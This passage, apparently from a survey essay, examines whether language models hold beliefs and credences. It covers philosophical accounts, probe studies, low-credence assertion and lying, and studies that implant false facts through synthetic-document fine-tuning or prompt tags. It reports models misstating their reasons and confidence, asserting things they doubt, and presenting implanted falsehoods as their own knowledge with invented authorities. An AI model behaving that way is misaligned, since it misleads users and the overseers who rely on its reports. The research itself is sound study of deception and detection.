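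Keeling and Street set aside models' own reports of confidence, since training teaches models to talk as people do. It is better to argue from the best explanation of what models can do. For example, a model can navigate a simulated environment by typing commands and then describe the layout. It might do this by relying on degrees of confidence about where things are, or by using statistical patterns in language. Probes show that activations contain information about which sentences are true, but they point out that a probe would also succeed if the model had *desires* that happened to correlate with the truth. Keeling and Street conclude that the evidence is inconclusive.

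If a model does have credences in this sense, then when it asserts something it has little confidence in, the conflict is within one mind. Its 30% confidence leads it to say "30%" in one conversation, while something else, such as training that rewards sounding sure, leads it to state the date without qualification in another. Given Keeling and Street's doubts about measurement, the 30% figure may instead be a measurement error, and the model may have believed what it said.

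Their 2024 paper predates Smolin and Wilder's finding that one hidden number predicts a strong model's answers to 16 different prompts. The finding strengthens the argument from the best explanation because a shared internal cause would account for it, but it doesn't show that this cause is the same kind of state as human confidence.

### Representations of the world

Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right part in thought and action. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions philosophers have placed on such representations. An internal state should carry information about the world, help cause what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and have arisen through selection, such as evolution. They argue that language models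 meet all five, with training as the form of selection.

One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes on its activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The model had apparently learned to compute the state of the board because this helped it predict the next move.

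Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that models have beliefs, because beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find the evidence from models playing games suggestive but not decisive. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* likewise argues that researchers can't identify beliefs from a model's internals without looking at its behaviour.

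Degrees of belief require still more, because representing a square as black is different from being 70% sure that it is black. The Othello probes tested only whether the model represented the square's state. If a model represents degrees of confidence, and its assertion and its stated probability both draw on the same representation, a low-credence assertion is again a conflict within one mind. But if the flat statement came from a remembered phrase and the 30% estimate from reasoning about railways, the model would have two representations that disagree, and neither would clearly be its credence.

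### Beliefs as predictions of behaviour

Interpretationists don't think that having beliefs requires any particular internal state. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, by which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

On this view, a low-credence assertion fits the attributed belief poorly. If the model's credence is 0.30, an interpreter would expect it to say "30%" and refuse an even bet on 1874, but not to assert the date. The interpreter can often improve the fit by adding a desire. If the model also wants to please a user who hopes for 1874, the assertion is expected, so interpretationism can account for lies and flattery. But an interpreter could make any attribution fit by adding a new desire for every awkward answer, so the added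 desire must help predict other answers too. If no reasonable set of beliefs and desires both fits the model's answers and predicts others, the interpreter should doubt that the model has beliefs about the subject.

The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses a similar test but draws a weaker conclusion from it. A system has a "quasi-belief" if people can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that this test is too permissive, since ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users. The essay argues that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

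Researchers can measure a model's quasi-beliefs without first deciding whether it has real beliefs. A model that consistently denies a sentence and then asserts it under pressure has contradicted its quasi-belief either way. ELIZA is also less of a problem than it seems, because attributing to it a quasi-desire to know more about people predicts little of its behavior beyond asking the next question.

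### Superficial beliefs

Eric Schwitzgebel's superficialism, a related view, holds that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour and related dispositions, whatever the system is made of. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) looked for such patterns in simple choices. In one set of problems, a language model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that mattered most. Each drug was always better than the other on at least one attribute.

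For each language model, the researchers fitted a simple formula to its choices:

logit P(A) = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f

Here P(A) is the probability of choosing option A, and d_f is A's rating on attribute f minus B's, with low, medium and high counting as −1, 0 and 1. The weight β_f measures how much attribute f matters, and β₀ measures any general preference for A. Suppose β₀ is 0, and A is one level better than B on efficacy, one level worse on safety, and otherwise the same. If the weights for efficacy and safety are 1.5 and 1.0, the sum is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the model chooses A 62% of the time. According to the formula, efficacy is the main reason for choosing A, even if the model's stated reason is safety.

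Across four families of models and three subjects, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute the model named matched the one inferred from its behaviour only 61.0% of the time. Many mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were nearly equal. The mismatch rate was 42% in such cases, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly dominated.

The researchers also tested 314 mismatches by removing attributes from the prompt. Removing the attribute inferred from behaviour changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The inferred attribute was therefore usually the better guide to what drove the choice, though the named one also mattered in many cases.

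These weights are priorities among attributes, not credences in sentences, and Freedman and Toni claim only a weak kind of belief that applies to such decisions. Their results still bear on low-credence assertion because they show that a model's reports about itself can be wrong. Suppose a model says it is 30% sure of 1874 but stakes money on the date, plans a centenary around it and defends it when challenged. A superficialist would probably say that the model believes the date and has misreported its confidence.

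### Text without a believer

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. On his sceptical view, a language model predicts text and doesn't itself hold beliefs. If a model writes "The station opened in 1874" and then puts its confidence in that date at 30%, both outputs would be likely continuations of the text before them, and the 30% wouldn't mean that the model doubts the date.

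In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the more radical position that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, the model hasn't asserted anything about the station, so it can't have asserted something it doubts.

The sceptical description fits a single pair of answers better than a large set. Smolin and Wilder's 16 answers vary together across cases, so a model's outputs on one subject are related. A sceptic can reply that they vary together because the same weights produced them all from the same information, and that this is evidence about prediction rather than belief. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

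Shanahan has also described language models as playing characters, sometimes a range of them at once, any of whom might have written the text so far. After "The station opened in", the speaker could still be a careful historian or a tour guide who makes up dates. On this view, if anyone has beliefs about the station, it may be the historian or the guide rather than the model.

### Which thing holds the belief?

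Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider which of the things associated with a language model, if any, would be a mind. They find three candidates most promising: a single running conversation, a character within one conversation, and a character that the model can produce in many conversations. Their case for the single conversation rests on attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, somewhat as memory connects moments of a person's life. Chalmers also attributes quasi-beliefs to the thread of a conversation rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

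The choice affects how a researcher should measure credence:

| Possible believer | Example | Where to measure its credence |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Everything that one version of a model learned in training | In many fresh conversations, taking an average |
| One conversation | The model together with the text of this chat so far | In a copy of the same chat |
| A character in one conversation | A tour guide whom the user asked the model to play today | In a copy of the chat, while the model is still in character |
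| A character across conversations | The assistant that training produced | In many chats in which the model is acting as the assistant |

Suppose a model playing a tour guide says that a station opened in 1874, and the same model, as the ordinary assistant, says in another chat that this is probably false. If the weights hold the beliefs, one believer has contradicted itself, but if the characters hold them, the guide and the assistant disagree, and the guide may be sincere. On the second view, some of the statements that the MASK tests recorded as lies could be honest statements by a character.

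### How much depends on the conversation

Smolin and Wilder measured how much separate conversations with the same model differ. For each case, such as a game of Werewolf, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each produce five different pieces of reasoning without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability several times after each piece. Each model gave 750 answers in each of three areas, covering 30 cases.

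The researchers then calculated the share of the variation that came from the reasoning, known as the intraclass correlation:

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance between different pieces of reasoning about the same case, and V_within is the variance among answers that follow the same piece. The result was typically around 0.5, so about half the variation in a model's stated probability for a case came from which reasoning it produced. Suppose the answers for one case have a standard deviation of 0.14, or a variance of about 0.02. Keeping the reasoning the same would halve the variance to about 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.10.

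A share of one half could describe a model whose answers all fall between 0.60 and 0.62, or one whose answers run from 0.20 to 0.90. Because the share doesn't measure the size of the differences, Smolin and Wilder also tested whether answers that followed one piece of reasoning could predict answers that followed another. They usually could to some extent, but answers that followed the same reasoning were generally better predictors, sometimes much better. Beliefs seem to overlap considerably, but not fully, across conversations with one model.

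This complicates the usual test for low-credence assertion, which takes the assertion from one conversation and the credence from another. Suppose a model reasons its way to the answer 1874, becomes 80% sure of it and asserts it. In a fresh conversation, it reasons differently and gives that answer a 30% probability. If each conversation has its own beliefs, the test would wrongly record a low-credence assertion, because the speaker that asserted 1874 was 80% sure of it.

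She could avoid this by copying the conversation just before the assertion, then letting one copy answer the user and asking the other for its credence. The second copy would inherit the reasoning but also any instruction to mislead, so Asad and colleagues sensibly compromise by asking in both the original context and a fresh one. When both credences are low, as they were for Qwen's deceptive answers, it matters much less which believer we choose.

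### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also try to create a belief in a model and then test whether they have succeeded. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train a model on thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents, written by another model, that treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Each training run used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. The false claims ranged from plausible news about events after the model's training data ended to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

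The researchers compared the trained models with models that had only a persuasive system prompt. For each fact, they had Claude write 20 such prompts and used the most effective one. Leaving aside the most absurd facts, the results were broadly as follows:

| Test | False fact in the prompt | False fact from training |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven? | Mostly | Mostly |
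| Does it keep to the fact when told to question its beliefs? | Much less often | Mostly |
| Does it keep to the fact in a debate with another model? | Often not | Mostly |
| Does an ordinary truth probe classify the fact as true? | Mostly | Mostly |

Using a fact in practice and passing a truth probe therefore don't distinguish a deep belief from one that collapses when someone challenges it. The probe result is especially a problem for research on lying, because if a prompt can make a falsehood look true to a probe, the probe may be detecting what the model accepts for the purposes of the conversation. When a model plays a role, the probe could then indicate that the model believes what its character says.

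The instruction to question its beliefs told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. Slocum and colleagues also gave this instruction to a model they had told to pretend a false fact was true. The pretending model usually answered ordinary questions as if the fact were true, but did so much less often once it had to scrutinize its answers. The models fine-tuned on false facts changed their answers only slightly, which is good evidence that they weren't pretending in the same way.

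Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens also did almost nothing to dislodge the implanted facts. In one example, the model noted that recipes commonly recommend 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

### Playing along without instructions

A later instruction to tell the truth gives a model a reason to stop pretending if an earlier instruction made it pretend, but may not if the model learned to play along in training. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model has absorbed an implanted fact is much the same problem as checking whether an ordinary model believes something. In both cases, the model could be role-playing, or its beliefs could change with the context. Slocum and colleagues found such a change in a model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when they asked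 it to criticize a text containing it.

They looked for signs of hidden disbelief with a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more in the test set without implanting them. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of these subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

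The falsehoods that the probes couldn't distinguish from ordinary knowledge are the best candidates for real beliefs. But the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a falsehood that a probe detects. One probe was partly detecting how normal the text seemed, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The researchers also asked models trained only on synthetic documents to identify a *false* claim from their recent training. The models sometimes named the implanted fact, but they named it about as often when asked for a *true* claim, so they probably chose it because it was prominent in their processing, not because they disbelieved it.

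One result fits the idea that models have degrees of belief. The more probability a model gave to a false answer before training, the more firmly training implanted it, and this relationship accounted for roughly 60% of the differences between facts on most tests. Bayes' theorem predicts a similar pattern. If the training documents are 20 times as likely to exist when a claim is true as when it is false, they should raise a credence of 0.10 to 0.69 but a credence of 0.001 only to 0.02. The result isn't proof, because training might strengthen likely outputs more easily than unlikely ones even in a system with no beliefs.

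### Looking for signs of falsity

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on synthetic documents, each preceded by a tag containing the false fact that the document supported. They tested the model on new facts and measured its "belief rate", the share of responses that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

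The original model sometimes agreed with a tagged fact, but it nearly always attributed the fact to its source. After training, the model tended to present the fact as its own knowledge and even invented authorities to support it. But it gave up these facts under argument more readily than a model trained on a single fact in the usual way did, so a high belief rate didn't mean the belief was firm.

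Sutradhar and Roger therefore used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's intermediate activations are pushing it towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact in the tag. When the trained model did so, they were about as weak as when it recalled a true fact.

Some of this change may come from a general loss of sensitivity, since the trained model also showed fewer signs of falsity than the original for false statements outside the tag, though the signs were weakest inside it. A model generating a story also might not represent its sentences as false. The lens results are therefore evidence against the view that the model internally represents the statements as wrong while asserting them, but not against every kind of pretense.

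The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. The belief rate rose, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag. For facts about the model's own situation, they measured only whether its behaviour changed, and they do not claim that the model believed those facts.

If training produced a model that acted on a false claim in every setting and never gave it up under challenge, an interpretationist would say the model believed it. Under Keeling and Street's standard, the model would also need the right kind of internal state behind the behaviour. A better behavioural test couldn't settle that disagreement, because both sides already agree about what the model would do.
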